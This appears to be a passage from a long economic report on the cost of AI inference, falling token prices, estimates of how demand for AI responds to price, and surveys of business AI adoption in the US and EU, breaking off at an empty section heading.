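The philosopher Toby Ord thinks high inference costs are here to stay. He starts from Ho and Berg's data. They had credited about half of the gain in the Claude models to training and half to longer reasoning, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote longer answers than its predecessor even with extended thinking turned off. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), therefore compared the two models at equal output length:

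| Test | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer output (percentage points) | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Training also contributed to the gain in the third column, because reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of longer reasoning. But a customer who wants this gain has to pay for the extra tokens every time, up to 30 times as many on the mathematics test.

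Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), argues that using enough reinforcement learning to make long reasoning unnecessary would be far too expensive. On OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore added roughly half as many points, so matching the 60-point rise would take four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times the compute.

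The early increases in reinforcement learning were affordable because it began as about 1 per cent of training compute. Ord thinks it had roughly equalled pretraining in xAI's Grok 4. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord concludes that most further gains from reinforcement learning will need longer and longer outputs, which add to the cost of every answer.

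Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026, accepting much of this, including that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer outputs and that harder tasks often need more steps. His main objection is that the cost of any particular ability falls over time. Developers can train a small model on a large model's reasoning, make each token cheaper to produce, or teach a model to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. If an AI system could first do a complex job for $50,000 and the cost fell tenfold each year, the job would cost $500 after two years. If the cost fell fivefold each year, the lower end of Denain's range, the job would cost $2,000.

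Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold figure because it depends on slopes read from a few points on an OpenAI chart, and the company removed the numbers from the compute axis. Ord reproduces another version of the chart that has them, which answers part of this objection. Denain's stronger objection is that in a separate study, one reinforcement-learning method improved scores more than twice as steeply as another. On Ord's figures, doubling the slope would make reinforcement learning about as effective as inference for each tenfold increase in compute. But the separate study used much less compute than o1 and o3, so the improvement may not carry over.

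Denain and Ord are partly talking about different buyers. Denain's argument applies to someone with a fixed task who can wait for the cost to fall, while Ord's applies to someone who always wants the newest ability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, even as record scores have required more expensive models.

Their factual disagreement is about how long the fall can continue. Denain himself expects very small models will never have strong general abilities, however well developers train them.

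Recent OpenAI models fit his argument. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. Artificial Analysis had published its results for Astra ten weeks earlier.

OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both new models need fewer output tokens for demanding work. But lower token prices could explain the whole difference in cost between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Sol's listed prices are $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's, and its price for cached text is a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's. If Sol used as many tokens of each kind as GPT-6 Astra, a task would cost between 10 and 20 per cent as much.

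The match in overall scores also hides differences between tasks. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on its index of coding agents, mainly because its answers to questions about code more often left out key facts. GPT-6.1 Sol had been 2 points behind GPT-6 Astra on coding, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). A firm that uses AI mainly for programming might therefore have to accept worse results to get the saving.

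### Agents compared with people

A rising cost per task is less of a problem if the tasks are getting longer. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half its attempts. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), divides the cost of reaching that horizon by its length to get an hourly rate. Ord estimated from a METR chart that o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord warns that METR had estimated the OpenAI models' prices from o1's, which may have made the models look several times too expensive.

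A reply on a web forum, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, identifies a more basic problem. Ord's method divides the most that an agent may spend on any one task by the model's time horizon. To reach a two-hour horizon, a model has to complete some tasks much longer than two hours, and the budget must be large enough for those, so dividing it by two hours makes the hourly rate too high. In METR's data, GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, whereas Ord's method implies more than $10.

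Measured this way, recent models complete tasks near their time horizon for about 3 per cent of what a person would cost, and the reply finds no upward trend. It also calculates that time horizons would still double about every three months if firms spent no more than a thirty-second of the human cost on any task.

The 3 per cent figure covers only successful attempts, and agents probably succeed most often on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Including failures made a clear difference for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but little difference for most other models. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, a 50 per cent success rate raises the cost per success to 6 per cent of a person's cost, which is still a large saving.

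Longer tasks need more retries, which raises their cost. *Agent economics* assumes that the chance of success halves with each additional time horizon. If each attempt costs 3 per cent of what a person would be paid for the task, the agent is then cheaper than the person for tasks up to about five times its horizon. Cutting the price tenfold raises that limit to 8.4 times. Doubling the horizon instead raises it to about ten times the original horizon, so for long tasks a more reliable model can be worth more than a large price cut.

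### What firms paid in 2026

Ramp, a company that manages business spending, calculates an average price from what its customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that it had fallen 41 per cent since March. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reported further falls in October, along with an index from the data company Silicon Data:

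| Index | Peak price per million tokens | Later price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, September report | $1.15 in March | $0.68 | 41% |
| Ramp, October report | $1.22 in late February | about $0.63 | 48% |
| Silicon Data, October | $2.07 in late May | about $0.95 | 54% |

The different peaks in the two Ramp rows suggest that the company revised its data. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that by November the price had fallen another 21 per cent in a month.

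The average price paid per token fell partly because OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices, and partly because customers moved to cheaper models. Ramp found that frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53 per cent in August to 45 per cent in September. An OpenRouter founder told Phillips that agents also lower the average, because they reread so much cached text, which is billed at a discount.

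Because of this, the average price per token can fall sharply while each task becomes more expensive. At Sol's prices, with cached text at 10 cents per million tokens, a short chat that reads 2,000 new tokens and writes 1,000 costs 1.4 cents, an average of $4.67 per million tokens. An agent that reads 20,000 new tokens, rereads 970,000 from the cache and writes 10,000 costs 24 cents, an average of $0.24 per million tokens. If a firm replaced the chat with the agent, its average price would fall by 95 per cent and its cost per task would rise 17-fold, without any change in listed prices.

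The indices therefore can't show whether finished work became cheaper. Zhu's estimates of the change in cost per completed task were inconclusive, ranging from a 38 per cent yearly fall to a more than twofold rise. Zhu also withdrew an earlier estimate that had shown a decline.

Firms used more tokens, so total spending did not fall with prices. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Phillips that usage had risen for two months while spending stayed flat. In October, spending rose 1.65 per cent. If the 21 per cent price fall covers roughly the same month, usage must have grown by about 29 per cent (1.0165/0.79).

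Few firms have large AI bills. Kharazian reports that the median firm spent $16.32 per employee in October, while the median was $801 among the top 10 per cent of spenders and $10,200 among the top 1 per cent. That top 1 per cent supplies about 80 per cent of the business revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A change in how a few hundred programmers work can therefore affect total spending more than changes at thousands of ordinary firms.

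Some heavy users have set limits. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that Amazon and Meta scrapped internal leaderboards of AI use in May, and that Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Other firms now give employees a mid-priced model by default.

A bill can also jump because of the contract. Murphy (2026), in *AI will get cheaper. Enterprise AI bills probably won’t*, describes Pylon, a software company whose yearly Anthropic bill was set to rise from about $400,000 to $1.4 million, although its use had not surged. Pylon was about to pass 150 users, which would force it to move from a plan that included usage to one that charged for each token. The company responded by setting spending limits and requiring employees to get approval to use more.

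### The cost of usable work

For someone deciding whether to adopt AI, the cost to compare with the present way of working is the cost of a result good enough to use. If the user checks every attempt and starts again after a failure, the average is:

cost per usable result = (model cost per attempt + cost of checking) / share of attempts that succeed

Suppose each attempt costs $1, an employee spends $10 worth of time checking it, and half the attempts are usable. Each usable result then costs $22. A tenfold fall in the token price would save only $1.80 per usable result. At the original token price, a model that used twice as many tokens but succeeded 80 per cent of the time would lower the cost per usable result to $15, even though each attempt would cost $2 before checking.

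When checking is automatic, as when software tests check a program, the model accounts for nearly all of the task's cost, so a lower token price matters much more. Murphy, who runs a translation company and so has an interest in the argument, argues that a cheap translation saves little if a person has to spend a long time correcting it.

For now, people seem to do a lot of this supervision. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8 per cent in late 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The latter figure is about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. If agents worked without supervision, token use would probably drop less at weekends.

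If an existing model already does the work well, a buyer can budget for the cheapest adequate model. That cost will probably fall if the buyer can switch models. A buyer who needs an ability that only the newest model has should budget for its launch price and for long outputs.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like business customers to pay only for completed work, according to Roytburg. OpenAI would then pay for long reasoning and failed attempts, but customers would still have to decide what counts as complete.

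## Does a lower price lead people and firms to use more AI?

Many tasks that a model can do aren't worth the price. When the price falls, some of them become worth paying for, so existing customers use the model more and new customers arrive. Cheap inference also lets companies offer AI in free apps or add it to software that people already have, which reaches users who would never buy tokens. Once developers expect prices to keep falling, they can plan products that would lose money today.

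*State of AI* (2026), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z of 100 trillion tokens of usage, makes part of this argument. It describes how, after a few fast and capable models became very cheap, people built them into far more products, gave them longer texts and let them make more attempts, so total consumption soared. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) adds that firms take time to decide how far to use language models. A price change might therefore have little effect for months but a large one over several years. This makes the argument stronger but harder to test, because most of the evidence covers only the days or weeks around a price change.

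### When a price cut changes the decision

Suppose a firm is considering AI for one kind of work. It gains by adopting if

yearly benefit > yearly cost of use + yearly share of the fixed cost of adopting

The fixed cost includes choosing a tool, connecting it to the firm's software and training staff. Here are two invented tasks, one where usage costs 50 per cent of the benefit and one where it costs 1 per cent:

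| | Expensive to run | Cheap to run |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Yearly cost of use | $500 | $10 |
| Cost of use after a tenfold price cut | $50 | $1 |
| Highest fixed cost worth paying, before the cut | $500 | $990 |
| Highest fixed cost worth paying, after the cut | $950 | $999 |

If firms' fixed costs were spread evenly between zero and $2,000, the price cut would raise the share of firms using AI for the expensive task from 25 to 47.5 per cent. For the cheap task, the share would rise from 49.5 to 49.95 per cent.

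Each further price cut also has less effect. A second tenfold cut would raise the highest acceptable fixed cost for the expensive task only from $950 to $995. Researchers have measured yearly price falls of 5- to 13-fold for a given test score. At that pace, a task that costs half its benefit today would cost 1 per cent of its benefit in roughly one and a half to two and a half years. Further cuts would then do little to increase the use of AI for that task, though price may still hold back its use for newer and more demanding ones.

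A price cut also won't attract a buyer whose work the model can't do well enough. In Hao and Merrill (2026), *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, each consumer requires a minimum quality and won't pay for anything below it. Their theory suggests that cheaper computing may reach customers as better models instead of lower prices. If demand grows with the logarithm of quality, the most profitable model size rises roughly in proportion to the computing a dollar buys. Each token then costs about as much to produce as before, but comes from a larger model. But Hao and Merrill assume a single seller, and competition could force a real company to pass on more of the saving through lower prices.

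*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to work out how falling costs make more jobs worth automating. It compared the wages that US firms pay for visual tasks with the cost of building and running a computer-vision system to do them. At the costs of the time, only 23 per cent of those wages were worth replacing. In the paper's example, a bakery employs five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,400 a year, far less than a custom system would cost.

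In their analysis, automation spreads faster if costs fall quickly or if one supplier serves many firms, since each firm then pays only part of the fixed cost. Language model suppliers already serve many firms, so a bakery can rent a general-purpose model by the token without paying to have one built, although it still has to fit the model into its work. The 23 per cent figure therefore doesn't apply to language models, though the reasoning behind it does. For a small firm, sharing the fixed cost may matter more than a lower price per use.

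### New users, heavier use and switching

Price elasticity measures how strongly use responds to price. If the elasticity stays constant, halving the price has these effects:

| Elasticity | Use | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times |

Use rises in every case, but spending rises only if the elasticity is above one. Economists call this the Jevons effect, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. If tokens become cheaper because each takes less computation, total computation likewise rises only if the elasticity is above one.

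AI use can spread substantially without a Jevons effect. In the invented example, the tenfold price cut raises the number of firms using AI for the expensive task 1.9-fold, an elasticity of 0.28, but spending on that task falls by about four fifths.

A product can gain use from people who are new to AI, from existing users who do more, or from a rival's customers. New users spread AI to more people, heavier use makes it a bigger part of the same people's work, and switching between sellers need not add anything to the total. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) shows how much the difference matters. It asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25 per cent:

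| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Keep the current plan | 43.5% |
| Downgrade | 21.7% |
| Switch to a competitor | 20.3% |
| Stop using AI tools | 14.5% |

ChatGPT would lose 34.8 per cent of these customers, which implies an elasticity of about 1.4. But AI as a whole would lose only 14.5 per cent, an elasticity of about 0.6. The smaller figure is based on ten people's guesses about what they would do, and some of them might go back to a free version instead of giving up AI. People may also respond differently to a price cut than to a price rise.

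Customers can also spend their savings on better models. Demirer and colleagues ranked the tokens sold on OpenRouter by the test score of the model that produced them. They found that the median score rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. In a later journal version, quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, they conclude that firms are upgrading as prices fall. For these buyers, a lower price may improve the work AI does without increasing the amount of it.

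### Why rising use proves little

Use has grown while prices have fallen. Zhang and colleagues report that weekly use on OpenRouter rose nearly 14,000-fold, from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. At the yearly rate they estimate, the quality-adjusted price fell about 27-fold over the same period. Even with an elasticity of 1.1, close to the highest published estimate, that price drop would explain only a 38-fold rise in use, leaving a further factor of about 360 unexplained.

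Part of the remainder probably comes from developers who had bought tokens elsewhere and moved to OpenRouter. Agents account for more of it. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, analysed 380 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage and found that requests in which a model calls an outside tool rose from almost none of the tokens in 2024 to roughly half by April 2026. Agents use so many tokens per task that total use can multiply without more users.

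Better models also create demand by doing jobs that no earlier model could do. A quality-adjusted index treats an improvement as a price cut, but these jobs had no earlier price to cut. Rising spending therefore doesn't prove a Jevons effect. According to the Atlanta Fed (2026), US firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, a rise of 52 per cent. They might have raised their budgets just as much if models had improved and prices had stayed the same.

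Demand also affects prices. A company with idle chips may cut its price because too few people are buying, while a company with a popular model can charge more, as the developers of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash did when their promotional prices ended. In both cases use and price move in the same direction, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are.

### Estimates from the market for tokens

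To hold quality constant, Demirer and colleagues used the fact that many companies host the same open-weight model at different prices. They collected 32,539 daily observations from OpenRouter's public pages and measured how use varied with price. Borri and colleagues repeated the exercise with more detailed data licensed from OpenRouter. Positive numbers here mean that lower prices go with more use:

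| What the comparison holds fixed | Demirer and colleagues | Borri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The day | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| The day and the model | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| Each model's demand that day and each host's usual popularity | 1.11 | −0.28 |

Better models tend to cost more, so comparing the use of different models on the same day mixes the effect of price with that of quality. Comparing hosts of the same model avoids this, but a cheaper host may get more use because it is also more reliable. The strictest comparison therefore measures only how use of a model through one host changes when that host's price changes relative to other hosts' prices.

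The two groups disagree on that comparison. The estimate of 1.11 has a standard error of 0.22, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5. The estimate from the licensed data implies slightly more use at higher prices, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is consistent with an elasticity of up to about 0.4, which is still well below 1.11. The disagreement is hard to settle because the datasets cover different periods and neither group ran an experiment.

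Even if the elasticity of 1.11 is right, it is weak evidence about how AI spreads. When one host cuts its price, many of its new customers probably come from other hosts of the same model. OpenRouter's software also considers price when it chooses a host for customers who haven't picked one, so part of the response comes from the software rather than from customers' decisions. Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity of the whole market to be substantially smaller, and conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run.

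*State of AI* gives a far lower number. Across all the models on OpenRouter, a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. But this figure compares products of very different quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash and still had about one and a half times the use, while Qwen 2 7B cost about a third as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash and had roughly 1/5,900 of its use. These gaps mostly show that customers care about quality. *State of AI* doesn't try to establish whether lower prices caused more use, so its account of cheap models spreading everywhere is an interpretation of the usage data.

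Zhang and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of about 0.7 after adjusting for models' measured capability, speed and other features. Capability mattered much more than price. Improving it by one standard deviation multiplied a model's share of use by about 15, and they estimate that a seller would have to divide its price by roughly 53 to gain as much.

The estimate of 0.7 may be too low. A seller facing an elasticity below one could earn more by raising its price, because it would lose proportionally fewer sales. A company that wants to maximise profit should therefore raise its price, although one trying to win market share might not. Expensive models may also have advantages that the tests miss, which would hide some of the effect of price. But when Zhang and colleagues looked only at price changes for the same model, the estimate fell to 0.36, with a standard error of 0.22.

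They also found that the launch of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models in the winter of 2024–25 made a poor natural experiment, even though DeepSeek charged about a tenth of what its rivals did. Rivals' listed prices barely moved, and the same calculation gave similar answers in every other eight-week period they tried, because it was measuring the ordinary difference in use between cheap and expensive models.

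Zhang and colleagues estimate that customers take about five and a half weeks to make half their eventual adjustment after their options change. Daily comparisons like those of Demirer and colleagues may therefore miss much of the response.

### Cheap launches and open-weight models

Model launches offer some evidence on whether cheap models create new demand or only take it from other models. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that some releases on OpenRouter mainly attracted new users, while others drew customers from existing models. Demirer and colleagues, including Fradkin, extended this work by tracking use for 20 days before and after several launches.

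When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models. Its use grew without an obvious drop in use of the other leading models, and total use on the platform also grew. Only the launch of Grok Code Fast 1, which its developer, xAI, also promoted as fast and cheap, was followed by an unusual jump in total use.

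This fits the diffusion argument better than the elasticity estimates do, but it is weak evidence because a large new customer could have joined OpenRouter in the same weeks for other reasons. Some of the apparent new demand may also have come from people who had been buying the same company's models directly.

Open-weight models offer buyers a much bigger discount. Demirer and colleagues calculate that they cost almost 90 per cent less than closed models with similar test scores. Yet open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then fell back to 25 per cent by December. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80 per cent of tokens on average, although they cost six times as much as open ones. Many customers evidently turned down the saving, perhaps because the tests don't measure something they value or because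 they distrust open models.

The balance had shifted by mid-April 2026, when open-weight models handled 48 per cent of tokens but received only 15 per cent of spending in the licensed data that Borri and colleagues used. About 5 per cent of customers who tried a model were still using it in the twelfth week, whether it was open or closed.

In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two US House committees described the same shift among American companies. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, startups and large firms have started using Chinese models because the models are cheap, perform well and are easy to adapt. The chairs name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and treat the trend as a security risk.

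These companies show that some buyers will change supplier to save money, but they already used AI or had the staff to adopt it. Their switch adds to total use only if they spend the savings on more tokens. OpenRouter's figures can't be used to tell whether they do, because a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines is no longer counted.

### Sudden price cuts

A surprise price cut comes closer to an experiment, because any change in customers' behaviour right after it should be due mainly to the price. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, used OpenAI's price cuts and model launches in 2023 and 2024 this way. They couldn't see who was using AI, so they looked for traces of it in more than 13 million reviews on Trustpilot.

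Lerman and colleagues compared reviews linked to a confirmed purchase with unverified ones, which are easier to fake. In the seven days after a price cut or the launch of a new model, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. They suspect that some firms were using AI to attack competitors. The effect came mainly from launches rather than price cuts. The number of reviews also rose briefly after launches, but the data were too limited to detect a change after price cuts.

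Fake reviews are extremely cheap to generate. At GPT-3.5 Turbo's price in March 2023, writing a thousand 150-word reviews would have cost about 40 cents. A business that wanted fake reviews had little reason to wait for a lower price, so the result fits the threshold model but doesn't show how price affects the use of AI for expensive tasks.

Launches and price cuts are also hard to separate. In November 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo and cut the price of older models on the same day. GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, counts as a new model, but its output tokens cost 1/25 as much as GPT-4o's had at launch two months earlier. The measure is also indirect, because it can't distinguish AI-written reviews from other sudden changes in who was leaving unverified reviews.

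### What people do when AI is free

Trials of free access show roughly how much price cuts alone could raise use, because the price to the user can't fall below zero. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), firms gave randomly chosen employees a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, but didn't require them to use it for particular tasks. Use peaked at 55 per cent when the workers first got access and then declined modestly, so price wasn't what stopped the other 45 per cent from using it.

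*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a trial in which a hospital offered some patients a free chatbot before they saw a doctor. They used it before only 998 of 5,828 visits (17.1 per cent). Younger patients, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to try it.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers gave some students free ChatGPT accounts and allowed them to use AI. This raised their AI use by 65.9 percentage points compared with the other students, who hardly used it. The trial doesn't show how much of the increase came from the free accounts, because the same students also received permission to use AI.

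These trials compare having a tool with not having it, so they can't show how use would change if the price fell from, say, $20 a month to $10. People's reasons for wanting AI also differed greatly between trials. But in all of them, a sizeable share of people didn't use a tool that was free to them.

India has had a much larger test, though it wasn't randomised. In November 2025, OpenAI made a year of ChatGPT Go free there. The plan allows heavier use than the free version and had previously cost $54 in India, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Perplexity Premium Plans Go Free In India*. Google gave away its AI Pro plan through the telecoms company Reliance Jio, and the AI search company Perplexity gave away its $200 plan through Airtel.

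Soon after the offers began, Khaleej Times reported figures from the research firm Sensor Tower on daily users in India. ChatGPT had 73 million, more than twice as many as in the United States and 607 per cent more than a year earlier, but most of that year came before its free offer. Gemini's daily users had risen only 15 per cent since its offer launched, to 17 million, and some of that rise would probably have happened without the offer.

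The timing of downloads also suggests that the free plans were not the main cause. TechCrunch's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users* reports that growth in downloads of AI apps peaked in September and October 2025, at about 320 and 260 per cent year on year, before the ChatGPT and Gemini offers began. Basic versions of both were already free, so the offers gave people a better free product.

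Perplexity ended its Airtel offer in January, and OpenAI has since withdrawn free access to ChatGPT Go. The giveaways will have created lasting customers if many of the new users pay to keep their plans. There is little sign of that so far, since India accounts for about 20 per cent of the world's downloads of generative AI apps but only about 1 per cent of spending in them.

### Who is most limited by price

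Price matters little to people who already use AI for free. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that only 11.4 per cent of AI users at Middlebury, a US liberal arts college, paid for any AI service, while 88.1 per cent used the free version of ChatGPT. Cheaper inference can still help these students by letting companies offer better models and higher usage limits in the free version. This may be the main way ordinary users benefit from lower costs, but none of the elasticity estimates measure it.

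Most firms spend too little on AI for price to be a serious barrier. At the median firm in Ramp's data, free AI would save less than $17 per employee a month. The top 1 per cent of spenders could use the savings from a large price cut to do much more work with AI. Because those few firms account for most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, lower prices could greatly increase the number of tokens sold while hardly changing the number of firms that use AI.

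Price also tightly limits companies whose products need a lot of computation but earn little per user, such as free apps and AI agents that work for hours on a low-value task. Some kinds of use already run on very cheap models. Demirer and colleagues found that customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $0.16 for legal work, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation. The translation and legal customers may be short of money, or cheap models may be good enough for them.

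Among individuals, people on low incomes who need more than the free version have the most to gain from lower prices. A $20 monthly subscription pays for itself if it saves 24 minutes for someone whose time is worth $50 an hour, but it has to save ten hours for someone whose time is worth $2 an hour. Free chatbots already reach many people in poorer countries. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), a study of teachers in Sierra Leone, cites an estimate that low- and lower-middle-income countries account for about 25 per cent of web traffic to chatbots, compared with about 15 per cent of traffic to search engines. For people there who already use the free versions, lower prices would mostly bring better models and heavier use.

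## What besides price decides whether AI is adopted?

About a fifth of US firms use AI. Few of the others would struggle to pay for a chatbot subscription, which costs about $20 a month, so something besides its price must be holding many of them back.

### How many firms and people use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 per cent said yes between December 2025 and May 2026. The latest figure in that period was 19.8 per cent. TechInformed cites just over 21 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, from a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that uses the same survey. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37 per cent used AI. Use grew among firms with 20 or more employees but hardly changed among smaller ones.

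In the European Union, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.1 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2025, according to Gruppo TIM's digest of official statistics, *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). The 2025 figure is not directly comparable with the similar US rate, because the European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, and more than half of US firms have fewer than five.

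Much larger figures are also in circulation, and most of them are compatible with these because they count different things:

| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| US workers who used it for work daily in the past week | 12% |
| US workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | 78% |
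| Organisations worldwide that regularly use AI in at least one function | 88% |
| Organisations worldwide where AI contributes at least 5% of operating profit | 6% |

Most of the US figures date from late 2025 and come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), which compares three surveys. The weighted figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). The last two rows come from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which The Next Web quotes in *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*.

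Measured adoption depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use "in any of its business functions", so a factory whose office staff write advertisements with a chatbot can answer yes. After the change, the reported rate in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159 per cent, from under 5 per cent to about 12 per cent.

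Counting workers instead of firms also raises the figure, because firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 per cent of US firms but employ 56 per cent of the workers. Allen thinks this probably explains much of the gap between the Census Bureau's 18 per cent and the executives' 78. But when Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census data by employment, the rate rose only to 32 per cent, which closes less than a quarter of the gap. The rest may come from who answers and how they understand the question. Executives may feel pressure to report that they use AI, while people answering the Census Bureau may think occasional use doesn't count. Only about 10 per cent of the businesses the Census Bureau contacted for its detailed AI questions replied, though that still gave it about 117,000 answers.

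Firms and workers counted as AI users may not use it much. In the survey of executives, the most common answer was up to an hour a week. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

Adoption also varies widely between countries where the big developers charge about the same for tokens. In 2025, 42 per cent of firms in Denmark used AI but only 5.2 per cent in Romania, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Price may explain part of this eightfold difference, because an hour of saved work is worth less where wages are low, which makes the same price harder to justify. But price can't explain why 39.7 per cent of US firms in the information sector use AI and only about 14 per cent of retailers do.

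### The reasons firms give

The Census Bureau asks firms why they do "not plan to use Artificial Intelligence (AI) during the next six months", and they can choose several reasons. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* gives the answers for that state, where adoption closely matches the national average. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, puts a similar question only to firms that considered AI and decided against it. The website AI World reports those answers:

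| Reason | North Carolina firms not planning to use AI | EU firms that considered AI but did not go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63% | – |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | 22% | – |
| Lack of skilled staff or relevant skills | 6% | 70% |
| Privacy (or security, in North Carolina) | 22% | 53% |
| Unclear legal consequences | – | 54% |
| Technology not mature enough | 13% | – |
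| Cost | 7% | 38% |

A dash means the sources give no figure for that reason. Cost ranks low on both lists, but European firms mention it five times as often, probably because of which firms were asked. A roofing company that has never thought about AI can tick "not applicable" without looking up a price, whereas a firm that has considered a project knows what it would cost.

The two results are much closer as shares of all firms. In North Carolina, 56.4 per cent of businesses don't plan to use AI, and the 7 per cent of those that cite cost make up about 4 per cent of all businesses. BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* points out that the European group is only 11.1 per cent of firms, and the 38.4 per cent of that group that cite cost are also about 4 per cent of all firms. The match is partly luck, since the surveys cover different kinds of firm and another fifth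 of North Carolina businesses were unsure about their plans. Still, both suggest that only about one firm in 25 has decided against using AI and cites cost as a reason.

It is also unclear whether firms that answer "too expensive" or "costs too high" mean the fee for using a model or the price of a whole project, including consultants and staff time. A firm that chooses "lack of skills" may have a cost problem too, because it could hire someone with the skills if it were willing to pay.

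NFIB (2025), a lobby group for small US businesses, asked owners about new technology in general. Among those who hadn't introduced any recently, 20 per cent said it was too expensive, and a quarter said nothing on the market would meaningfully improve their business. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but price doesn't seem to deter small firms from AI more than from other technologies.

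A lower price may have more effect than these answers suggest. An owner who says AI doesn't apply to the business is judging the products that exist now. If tokens become cheap enough, the company that makes the owner's booking software may add an assistant at no extra charge, and the owner may start using AI without deciding to buy it. Surveys of non-adopters also leave out existing users, who may use AI much more after a price cut. The effect could also be smaller than the answers suggest, because a firm that complains about the price may find another reason to wait once the price has fallen.

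### Costs outside the token bill

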